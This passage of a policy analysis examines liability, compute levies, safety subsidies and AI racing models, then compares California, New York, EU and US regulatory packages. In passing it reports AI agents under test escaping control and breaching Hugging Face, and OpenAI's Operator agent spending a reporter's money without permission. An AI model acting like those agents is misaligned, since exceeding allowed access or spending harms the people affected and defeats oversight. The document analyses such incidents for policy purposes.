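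The moderate levy should still lean towards caution. Society would lose 3.2 if the levy and research budget were designed for *k* = 1 and *k* were actually 4, but only 1.6 if they were designed for 4 and it were actually 1. In this model, the net benefit of any fixed policy falls at a constant rate as *k* rises, so the government should set policy for the average value. If *k* is almost certainly 2 but has a 5 percent chance of being 42, the government should plan for the average, which is 4. A small chance of extreme harm can justify a much stricter policy than the most likely estimate would.

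A limit on compute can serve as a backstop for very large training runs if the levy is too low or labs value compute more than expected. It should be high enough that labs rarely reach it in normal conditions, since the levy's flexibility is lost if the limit always binds. A cap on the number of people who can use a model during its trial period is a similar backstop for release.

Setting the subsidy rate requires less information about harm. As long as the four labs pay for all the harm they cause, the 75 percent rate is right for any value of *k*. If they can't pay for all of it, the right rate depends on the share they do pay for, which depends on how large the harm is.

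Governments can also schedule revisions, for example by requiring a new levy rate and research budget every year. If new evidence showed that *k* was 4 rather than 2, doubling the levy to 1 would raise the net benefit from 1.0 to 1.5. Increasing research to about 4.7 units while keeping the levy at 0.5 would raise it to 1.7, but research takes years, so the levy would have to change first. Revision helps only with damage that society survives and can reverse. It also gives labs a reason to hide accidents if reporting them raises the levy, so the evidence should come partly from outside auditors.

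Officials can set the rate of a research subsidy without estimating harm, but they need an estimate to set the total budget for public research. In the four-lab model, the best budget is 1.9 units if *k* is 1 and 4.3 if it is 4. The first 1.9 units are worth funding at all three values of *k*, so only the next 2.4 depend on the estimate. The model assumes that research works. In a third of Jones's simulations, however, the best budget is zero, often because spending does too little to reduce the risk. A government that doubts its estimate of harm may therefore learn more by first checking whether the research it already funds makes systems safer.

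## How competition between labs changes the effect of each instrument

In the four-lab model, a lab's gain depended only on its own compute. Real labs also compete to be first, because the leader can take customers and investment from the others.

### The prize for arriving first

Suppose three labs compete for a market worth $300 billion, and each has a one in three chance of winning it. If one lab spends $5 billion to speed up development and raises its chance to 40 percent, its expected winnings rise by $20 billion, and its rivals' combined expected winnings fall by the same amount. If each rival then spends $5 billion to catch up, all three labs are back at a one in three chance, but they have spent $15 billion in total and have less time for testing.

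A lab that has to pay for harm still wants to win the market, and so does a lab that receives a safety subsidy. A levy could stop the first lab from speeding up only if it cost the lab more than $15 billion, even if the extra speed did little harm.

Gan's racing model gives an idea of how strong this motive might be. Three labs each choose how much compute to put into capability research on the way from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept another month of delay when it took at least 0.25 percentage points off the sum of the monthly risks. That makes up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it takes off

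*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, a rate of 0.25 percent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half, this comes to about 8.3 percentage points, or 33 times as much. The prize accounts for 7.5 of them.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
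|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race but count all the danger they add to the industry | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs race at full speed only when they both compete for the prize and ignore most of the danger they add. Removing either cause would slow them a great deal. Liability could in principle make them take all of that danger into account, but in this model a catastrophe leaves no lab able to pay damages.

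Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs from the AI Futures Project, and assumed the 50 percent research share, the discount rate and the size of the prize. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would pick the 50 percent share. The model therefore can't show that labs race this fast, but it can estimate how much a rule might slow them if they do. The 69-month pace would suit the labs but might not suit society.

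The result also depends on the danger being large. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the prize explains less than half of the difference on average. If that probability is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes labs choose a 50 percent research share, because they are impatient and disregard shared danger enough to go past that share anyway.

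### When dearer compute makes labs safer

A levy on compute slows the race but also makes safety work more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model labs that buy compute and split it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a lab's chance of winning, and safety reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts all of them. If a lab uses *X*ₚ of compute for performance and *X*ₛ for safety, then

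performance: *p* = *B* *X*ₚ^β

safety: *s* = *A* *X*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ)

Here *s* is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 percent chance of no disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is, α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe.

Putting the first equation into the second shows that safety rises with *X*ₛ^α and falls with *X*ₚ^(θβ). When compute gets more expensive, labs buy less of it for both purposes. They lose some safety research, but their systems are also weaker and easier to make safe. For identical labs, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if

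θβ > α

(The paper's introduction words this condition the wrong way round, but its equations and its numerical example agree on this version.)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the condition is that θ is greater than 1. Two labs each have a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster, so the chance that neither does is 81 percent. A levy then leads both labs to halve the compute they use for performance and for safety. If θ is 1.5, each lab's odds of causing no disaster improve by 19 percent, and the chance that neither causes one rises to 84 percent. If θ is 0.5, each lab's odds worsen by 16 percent, and the chance falls to 78 percent. In the full model the labs would also change how they split their compute, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

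Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which helpful and harmless chatbots improved similarly as the models grew, which suggests that cheaper compute could sometimes increase safety. But a chatbot's polite answers are weak evidence of how hard it will be to contain an agent that can break into computers. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same work, suggests that more expensive compute will probably help if safety needs a growing share of compute as systems get stronger. The model can't be solved with algebra, so these results come from testing many combinations of numbers.

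### Giving one lab an advantage

A government might prefer to give cheap compute to the lab it trusts most. In the model, a large enough subsidy to any one lab makes a disaster very unlikely, because that lab's rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that labs want only to win. A lab that also wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake might keep rushing after its rivals dropped out.

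A smaller subsidy can backfire because a rival that falls slightly behind may cut its safety work to catch up. Jensen and colleagues model two labs, one twice as productive as the other, and test a subsidy that halves the price of compute for one of them. When stronger systems are moderately harder to make safe, it is best to subsidise the leader, which is then under a little less pressure. When they are much harder, it is best to subsidise neither lab. When they are hardly any harder and either lab could cause a disaster, subsidising the leader does more damage than subsidising the laggard.

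Whether the government should help the more safety-conscious lab depends on why that lab is more safety-conscious. If it thinks safety is difficult while its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, the government should help the worried lab. If instead it expects to suffer more from a disaster than its rival would, helping the rival is often better, because the rival then feels less pressure to hurry and the cautious lab won't cut its safety work much to keep up.

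### How safety money becomes money for speed

Even if a subsidy pays only for safety research, a lab can respond by moving its own money from safety to capabilities. Suppose a lab with $1 billion plans to spend $100 million on safety and the rest on capabilities, and the government gives it another $50 million for safety. If the lab then cuts its own safety spending to $50 million, it has an extra $50 million for capabilities. It hasn't relabelled any research, and an auditor checking the grant would find the full $50 million in the safety team's accounts.

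In a race, that $50 million is worth more to the lab because it can use the money to take customers from rivals. The rivals then have a reason to match the lab's new spending, perhaps with money from their own safety budgets.

Safety research can speed up a race even when the lab spends every dollar as intended. In Gan's model, making safety research 1.5 times as productive lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent if labs keep their old pace. But each month of delay now prevents less harm, so labs raise capability research from 50 to 78 percent of compute. The probability then falls only to 59 percent, so the faster race cancels about a third of the benefit.

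Forcing every lab to use more compute for safety has a similar effect. If the rule requires 25 percent of compute for safety, racing labs take compute away from customers until capability research has the other 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54 percent. If a rule for all labs also limited capability research, the probability would fall to about 4 percent.

### Paying for safety that labs achieve

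The government could make money depend on how safe a lab is, not on what it buys. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a follow-up by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, compares three policies:

- cheaper inputs for safety research
- a subsidy on all of a lab's spending if an auditor certifies that its plans meet a safety threshold
- a penalty for labs whose plans fail the audit

All three do more for safety than a general compute subsidy. The certified subsidy and the penalty can make labs significantly safer than cheaper inputs would, at significantly lower cost. A lab can't qualify for the certified subsidy by replacing its own safety spending with the grant, because its whole plan has to meet the threshold. The auditor also judges how safe the lab will be after receiving the subsidy, so the lab can't pass and then use its advantage to take more risks.

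Each lab may prefer a slower, safer race but fear that a rival will break the safety standard. A penalty large enough to make violations unprofitable protects the labs that comply, so a lab may welcome a severe penalty for itself if its rivals face it too.

The two policies affect the speed of development differently. A subsidy on all of a certified lab's spending gives it more money for capabilities as well as safety, while a penalty gives it nothing extra. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that rewarding firms for following safety measures can speed up development while keeping their choices safe. Faster development is welcome if the measures remove most of the danger, but not if speed is itself dangerous. Jensen and colleagues point out the opposite risk in that earlier work, where taxes on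 unsafe development could overregulate and hold back useful innovation.

Both policies also need an auditor who can measure safety. A spending plan is easier to check than a model's behaviour, but a lab can spend a lot on safety and still build a dangerous system. If the threshold is poorly chosen, the government will reward labs for passing the audit and give them more money to race.

### How the number of labs matters

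More competitors usually make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

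When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account of the work from the authors' university (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

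Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical number of firms. Below that number, they can make AGI safer because each firm has more to spend on safety, while above it they increase the danger. A compute levy takes resources away, so it might help in a race among many labs and do harm in one between two or three. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government would have to weigh that against higher prices and the power it would give a few companies.

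In Gan's model, two labs put 11 percent of compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent, while four labs put in 95 percent and the chance is 81 percent. Gan assumes here that the industry's danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's tests of up to five labs.

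In Tsoy's model, competition generally raises investment in safety among the businesses that buy AI. But these businesses aren't racing to invent AI, and Tsoy acknowledges that the results may not hold in fast-changing industries. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes release their systems too late, because each waits to learn from its rivals' experiments. Firms are more likely to race to release too early when their technologies are more alike, because a rival's experiment then reveals more and a head start may be their only advantage.

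### How much liability would stop a race

Liability must be surprisingly large to stop a lab that expects its rival to go ahead anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals, such as countries or companies, deciding whether to release AGI first. The winner takes everything, but both suffer if the system causes a catastrophe.

Suppose two rival labs can each release a system that costs $100 billion to release and has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each lab $10 trillion. If the system is safe, it is worth $1 trillion to the lab that releases it first. That lab expects to lose $200 billion (0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 − 100 = −200, in billions of dollars). But a lab that holds back while its rival releases the system expects to lose $1 trillion, since it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of earning the $1 trillion.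 Both labs therefore try to be first. Making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't change their choice, because each lab would lose the same amount from it whichever one released the system.

Private liability changes the choice because only the rival that releases the system has to pay. In this example, a rival would hold back only if it had to pay more than $8 trillion after a catastrophe, and a larger prize would raise that threshold. Tan finds that liability has to reach 2*D*, where *D* is the catastrophe's cost to one rival, to prevent every release that leaves the two worse off overall, though a smaller liability still prevents some releases. Here 2*D* is $20 trillion. Under Tan's formulas, half of that would already stop a rival from releasing a system at an expected loss to itself, and the other half makes it count the loss to its competitor.

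No lab could pay such sums after a catastrophe, so Tan proposes that it deposit money beforehand, for example in an escrow account. It would forfeit the deposit if it released a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. The deposit could also be much smaller than the liability, because in Tan's equation the lab pays liability only if the system proves unsafe, which has a 10 percent chance in the example. If the lab were certain to lose the deposit, $800 billion would deter it as much as $8 trillion in liability. Most companies still couldn't afford that, but they could perhaps afford a deposit meant to deter severe accidents that society would survive.

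Tan would also make the winner share its gains through a treaty or contract known as a windfall clause. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the value of a safe system to prevent every harmful release. With an even split, neither rival has a reason to hurry. The model has a fixed cost of investment, so it can't show how much useful work this sharing would discourage.

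The argument assumes that if one rival waits, the other will release an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins and can both hold back if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first. In Gan's model, too, a lab that slows down lowers the total risk. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow a race, because the prize for winning remains. OpenAI's decision to slow its training after the breach of Hugging Face is some evidence against this prediction, but only weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

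### One careful lab or a rule for all

A lab that slows down alone gives up part of the prize but removes only part of the danger. In Gan's three-lab model, when one lab cuts capability research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction about 27 percent as large as the common rule achieves. If the lab cuts only to 10 percent, its rivals cut to 46 percent and the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three cut to 10.

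Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one lab can convincingly commit to moving carefully, its competitors will slow down in response. In Gan's model, competitors also slow down when one lab cuts its speed a lot, but not by enough to make a rule unnecessary. Their response to a small cut depends on how valuable the prize is compared with the rest of their business, and if the prize is small they may even speed up. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it leaves the race as fast as before.

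A levy has the same weakness if it covers only some labs. A lab that pays it has higher costs than its rivals, as it would if the government subsidised those rivals. It may then cut safety work to keep up, or fall behind labs that pay nothing.

Gan finds one other way to slow the race as much as a common rule would, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added, because that research would advance every lab at once. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so some of the race would remain. Publishing would also give the findings to foreign labs, which the model doesn't include.

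### Relocation and foreign rivals

Foreign labs limit how far one country can slow its own. When Gan allows a common rule to delay development by at most 12 months, the best rule puts 7.7 percent of compute into capability research and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Without the limit, the probability would be 6 percent. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, which makes a 12-month limit plausible. However, Gan's figures don't include any danger from the Chinese labs.

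Labs may also move abroad to escape a stricter rule or a levy. A condition on selling AI in a large market would still bind them, but it wouldn't cover a lab that never sells there or a dangerous test carried out abroad before any sale.

Researchers disagree about whether a foreign rival would slow down too. RAND, using a mathematical model of competition between countries, suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It objects that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes the other country more likely to race. If the second objection is right, a country can't treat its rival's speed as fixed when it chooses its own. But a government can't predict from either argument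 how a particular rival would respond to a levy or a safety rule.

Safety research has an advantage here, because foreign labs can use published results even if they are not bound by the law of the country that paid for them. The four-lab model can illustrate this if two of its labs are abroad, although it leaves out the race between labs. The table shows the net benefit to everyone in both countries when the government chooses the best levy and research budget for each case.

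| Policy | Levy binds all four labs | Foreign labs escape the levy but use the research | Foreign labs escape the levy and don't use the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy alone | 0.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Levy and public research | 5.0 | 4.8 | −2.4 |

Losing half the labs halves the levy's effect but barely weakens the combined policy, as long as foreign labs use the research. If they don't, the combined policy does little better than the levy alone. The government therefore has a reason to fund methods that foreign labs can adopt cheaply and would want to use.

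## Packages that governments have enacted or been offered

Governments have done more to make labs disclose their risks than to hold them liable for harm or pay for safety research. In California, for example, one law combined a compute threshold with a plan for public computing, and another began as a bill offering protection from lawsuits in return for certification. By December 2026, the state had not funded the computing or granted the protection.

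### California's threshold and CalCompute

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally.

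The law regulates how much care labs take, and the labs pay the cost of complying. The summaries of internal use are valuable because the breach of Hugging Face began inside a lab. But each lab writes its own framework, so a lab can comply with little effort if its framework promises little. The law also exempts incident reports and risk assessments from public-records requests, which protects sensitive details but keeps other labs from learning much from these documents.

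Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. If keeping a promise in its framework would cost such a company $5 million, the penalty for a single violation wouldn't be enough to make it do so, though the risk of a scandal or a lawsuit might.

California's SB 53 requires AI labs to report incidents, mostly those that cause death or injury or in which a catastrophic risk materialises. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that advocates of stricter rules want the requirement to cover more events like the recent hackings. The article describes SB 53 as a compromise that followed Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. The vetoed bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down,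 and would have clarified labs' legal liability.

SB 53 also includes a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, describes a consortium of 14 unpaid members who would work out what the cluster should cost, who should pay for it and who could use it. Their report would be due by January 1, 2027. But the CalCompute section becomes operative only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

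StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May. An independent group, also named CalCompute, then formed a consortium with the approval of the Government Operations Agency and is preparing the report. The group has asked donors for $3,700 for language models and $10,000 for computing. At $2 per chip-hour, $10,000 would pay for a 20,000-chip cluster for 15 minutes.

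California did fund other research. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) lists one-time grants of $13 million for research on Jordan syndrome and $10 million for a climate change institute.

Even with funding, CalCompute would be only partly a safety subsidy. The statute's aims are research that benefits the public and wider access to computing. Daniel Romo, who directs the consortium, told StateScoop that oversight of AI safety was "such a small aspect" of its purpose.

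### A surcharge on audits

In November 2026 a panel of four experts gave Newsom recommendations that would link a rule and a subsidy more closely. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel wants the state to require independent audits, order dangerous models shut down if a lab refuses to act, and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The panel also recommends funding the CalCompute cluster with a surcharge on the fees that labs pay auditors. StateScoop reports that independent researchers could use the cluster to test advanced systems and evaluate safety measures.

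If five labs each spent $20 million a year on audits, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $10 million a year, enough to run CalCompute as a modest research programme. But the surcharge would tax something that reduces harm. Some labs would buy fewer audits if they were voluntary, and labs would have a reason to choose cheaper ones even if the state required them. A fee of $1 million on each of ten training runs above SB 53's threshold would raise the same amount and discourage very large runs instead.

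The recommendations are not law. CalMatters reports that legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, supported funding CalCompute during his campaign. In his statement on the report, Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### What survived in SB 813

Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Under an early version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

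*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy researcher Dean Ball, proposes a similar exchange. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names as the bill's source.

The final law does not include the presumption. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm. A lab can therefore show the court its audit, but the audit doesn't give it immunity. The clause might help victims, since it also covers audits that found serious faults. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a lab liable.

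The law gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organizations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported in November that Newsom had ordered agencies to speed this up. No lab has to hire an auditor, and labs that do must pay for it themselves. The law therefore covers only the precautions of labs that volunteer, and it provides no money for research.

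Labs also choose their auditors. SB 813 bars an auditor from accepting payment that depends on the result, but a lab can still hire a different auditor the next year. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with labs. The panel therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

### A lawsuit under older law

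California has also used its existing liability law. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face and related incidents. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the breach "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably endangers the public.

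California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

Hugging Face chose not to sue, but a public official can act on behalf of everyone the tests endangered. How much the suit deters labs depends on what they stand to lose. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, and KPBS reports that he also seeks damages.

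Giving up profits can cost a lab much less than paying for harm. In the earlier example of a lab that could isolate its training runs, skipping isolation saved the lab $1 million a run and added $5 million in expected harm to others. If a court takes back only the $1 million, the lab is no worse off than if it had isolated the run. If the lab sometimes escapes detection, it still gains on average by skipping isolation.

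### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in 2026, it has the same thresholds as California's SB 53 (10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue). Labs have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CalMatters describes New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 as similar to California's.

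The New York law acts mainly on care, through disclosure, and includes no money for safety research. New York has separately committed up to $275 million to Empire AI, a computing centre for universities and research institutes. Unlike CalCompute so far, Empire AI is a real subsidy, but it supports research in many fields, and only some of its computing time will go to AI safety.

### Europe's liability law and research money

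In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, one of two liability laws it planned that would apply to AI. The directive would have made it easier to sue a developer or user for carelessness. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

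The EU's revised Product Liability Directive remains in place. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, which American courts have mostly declined to do. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the victim shows that it is likely.

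This is the strongest new liability rule in these packages for harm from released models. But it would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim, the directive excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, and the agents were in a test, not on sale. The withdrawn directive might have been more useful in such cases because it dealt with fault instead of defective products.

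The revised directive also lets makers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. Safety research could strengthen liability by making more defects discoverable. If publicly funded researchers published a reliable way to detect deceptive models, a lab could no longer argue that nobody could have found the problem.

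The EU funds AI research, and the Commission aims to spend about €1 billion a year on AI through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. That is far more than the UK's £27 million Alignment Project, but the money is for AI in general, including its use in industry and public services. Neither the liability directive nor the AI Act's threshold comes with a fixed budget for safety research, so the EU's rules and its research funding operate separately.

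### What Washington has offered

In September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to an Associated Press report that month, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. All three are measures of care, and the companies pay for them. The agreement is nonbinding, according to KPBS, so a lab that found the measures expensive could drop them.

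Public promises can still have legal effects. Bonta claims in his suit that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and a state could try the same argument against a lab that ignored the accord. This gives labs a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

Liability bills in Congress have gone in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would protect developers from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. Neither bill would fund safety research. As of December, Congress had also not passed the three bills on blocking dangerous models. CalMatters reports that Scott Wiener,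 who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and promises to introduce AI safety legislation there.

Federal action could also remove parts of the state packages. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, but Congress could override them. If Congress did so without replacing them, labs would no longer have to meet the duties under SB 53 and RAISE and would have no new reason to take care.

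The main federal subsidy is computing time from the National AI Research Resource. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024. The subsidy comes with no liability or compute rules.

### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball's proposal links liability protection to voluntary certification. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify labs that meet a "heightened standard of care", and labs that took part would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers would compete on cost, methods and technical standards.

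The certificate would cover the lab's practices as a whole. Ball thinks rules for individual models go out of date too quickly, because labs update models almost weekly and new training methods can produce frontier models below a compute threshold. A certifier could also pass safety information between labs, which might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. This could spread some safety knowledge without a subsidy.

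In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) compares ordinary liability (the stick), immunity in return for audits and disclosure (the carrot), and compensation that victims receive without proving fault (the net). He recommends further work on how to combine the three.

His examples show why one approach may not suit every harm. OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, a loss too small to justify a lawsuit. A compensation fund could refund the reporter, but it would deter labs only if their contributions rose with the harm they caused. If every lab paid the same amount, a careful lab would save nothing by preventing such errors.

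Supporters of the exchange can argue that the public gives up little, because liability for misuse is already weak, and gains precautions that take effect before anyone is hurt. Haykel adds that immunity encourages companies to be open about their practices, whereas negligence liability can discourage them from documenting risks.

Ball's protection doesn't extend to civil rights or consumer protection law, and it covers only misuse by customers. A lab would remain fully liable if its own test went wrong, as in the breach of Hugging Face.

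However, people harmed by misuse of a certified model could no longer recover damages from its maker, even if the criminal had no money. Because the lab would no longer pay for harm that remained after certification, it would have less reason to limit how widely it released a model or to look for precautions the certifier hadn't thought of. Certifiers might also compete for labs by requiring less of them. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would have to overcome the pressure that Saurous describes.

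A hypothetical example shows when each side is right. Misuse of a lab's model causes $8 million of expected harm. Certification requires a precaution that costs $1.5 million and cuts the expected harm to $3 million. The lab also knows of a second precaution, which works only if the first is in place. It costs $500,000 and cuts the expected harm further, to $1 million. The table gives the cost to society, which is expected harm plus spending on precautions, in millions of dollars.

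| Effect of certification on the damages a lab pays | If courts would otherwise charge it for 25% of harm | If courts would otherwise charge it for 75% of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Cuts them by a tenth | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Halves them | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Removes them | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If courts charge for 25 percent of the harm, the lab expects to pay $2 million in damages if it takes no precautions. Taking one precaution or both would bring its total cost to $2.25 million, so it takes neither. Full protection makes certification worthwhile, and the cost to society falls from $8 million to $4.5 million. If courts charge for 75 percent, the lab would take both precautions without the protection, but full protection leads it to drop the second, and the cost to society rises from $3 million to $4.5 million.

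Halving the damages works best in this example because it leads the lab to get certified when liability is weak and still gives it a reason to do more when liability is strong. The presumption in the early version of SB 813 offered this kind of partial protection. The final law's rule on audit evidence may be closer to the second row, where the benefit is too small to change what labs do.

A certified lab that still pays for part of the harm is subject to both liability and a safety standard. If it pays nothing, the government has replaced liability with the standard for the harms that the protection covers. This may be a good trade for misuse, where liability is weak, provided the standard is demanding, but it would be a bad one for labs' own accidents, where existing law gives victims a better chance of compensation.

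Stronger liability would also make the exchange more attractive to labs, because protection from suits that rarely succeed is worth little. Haykel notes that makers of self-driving systems escaped all liability in most cases until August 2025, when a jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. A carmaker would presumably value immunity more after that verdict.

### The packages compared

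| Package | Liability | Compute rule | Public money for safety research | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unchanged | Disclosure duties above 10²⁶ FLOP | CalCompute, unfunded | Labs |
| California's SB 813 | Audits count as evidence | None | None | Labs that choose an audit |
| California panel's proposals | Unchanged | Audits, more reporting, shutdown powers | CalCompute, from a surcharge on audits | Labs |
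| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | No new right to sue in New York | Disclosure duties, above 10²⁶ FLOP in New York | None in RAISE; New York funds general computing separately | Labs, and New York's taxpayers for computing |
| European Union | Strict liability for defective products | Safety duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Part of general AI research funding | Labs and taxpayers |
| White House accord | Unchanged | None | None | Labs that comply |
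| Ball's exchange | Protection from suits over misuse | None | None | Labs that opt in, and uncompensated victims |
| Haykel's three approaches | Liability, conditional immunity or no-fault compensation | None | None; a separate proposal offers a tax credit | Depends on the mix |

None of these packages combines a broad instrument with a comparably strong safety subsidy. The EU has the strongest liability and compute rules but no matching commitment to safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed both stronger accountability and a tax credit, but in separate documents, and the credit is only 25 percent. The California panel's plan comes closest to combining the two, because the same law could require audits and pay for independent research. But the research fund, at $10 million a year, would be only a tenth of what the five labs in the example spend on audits.
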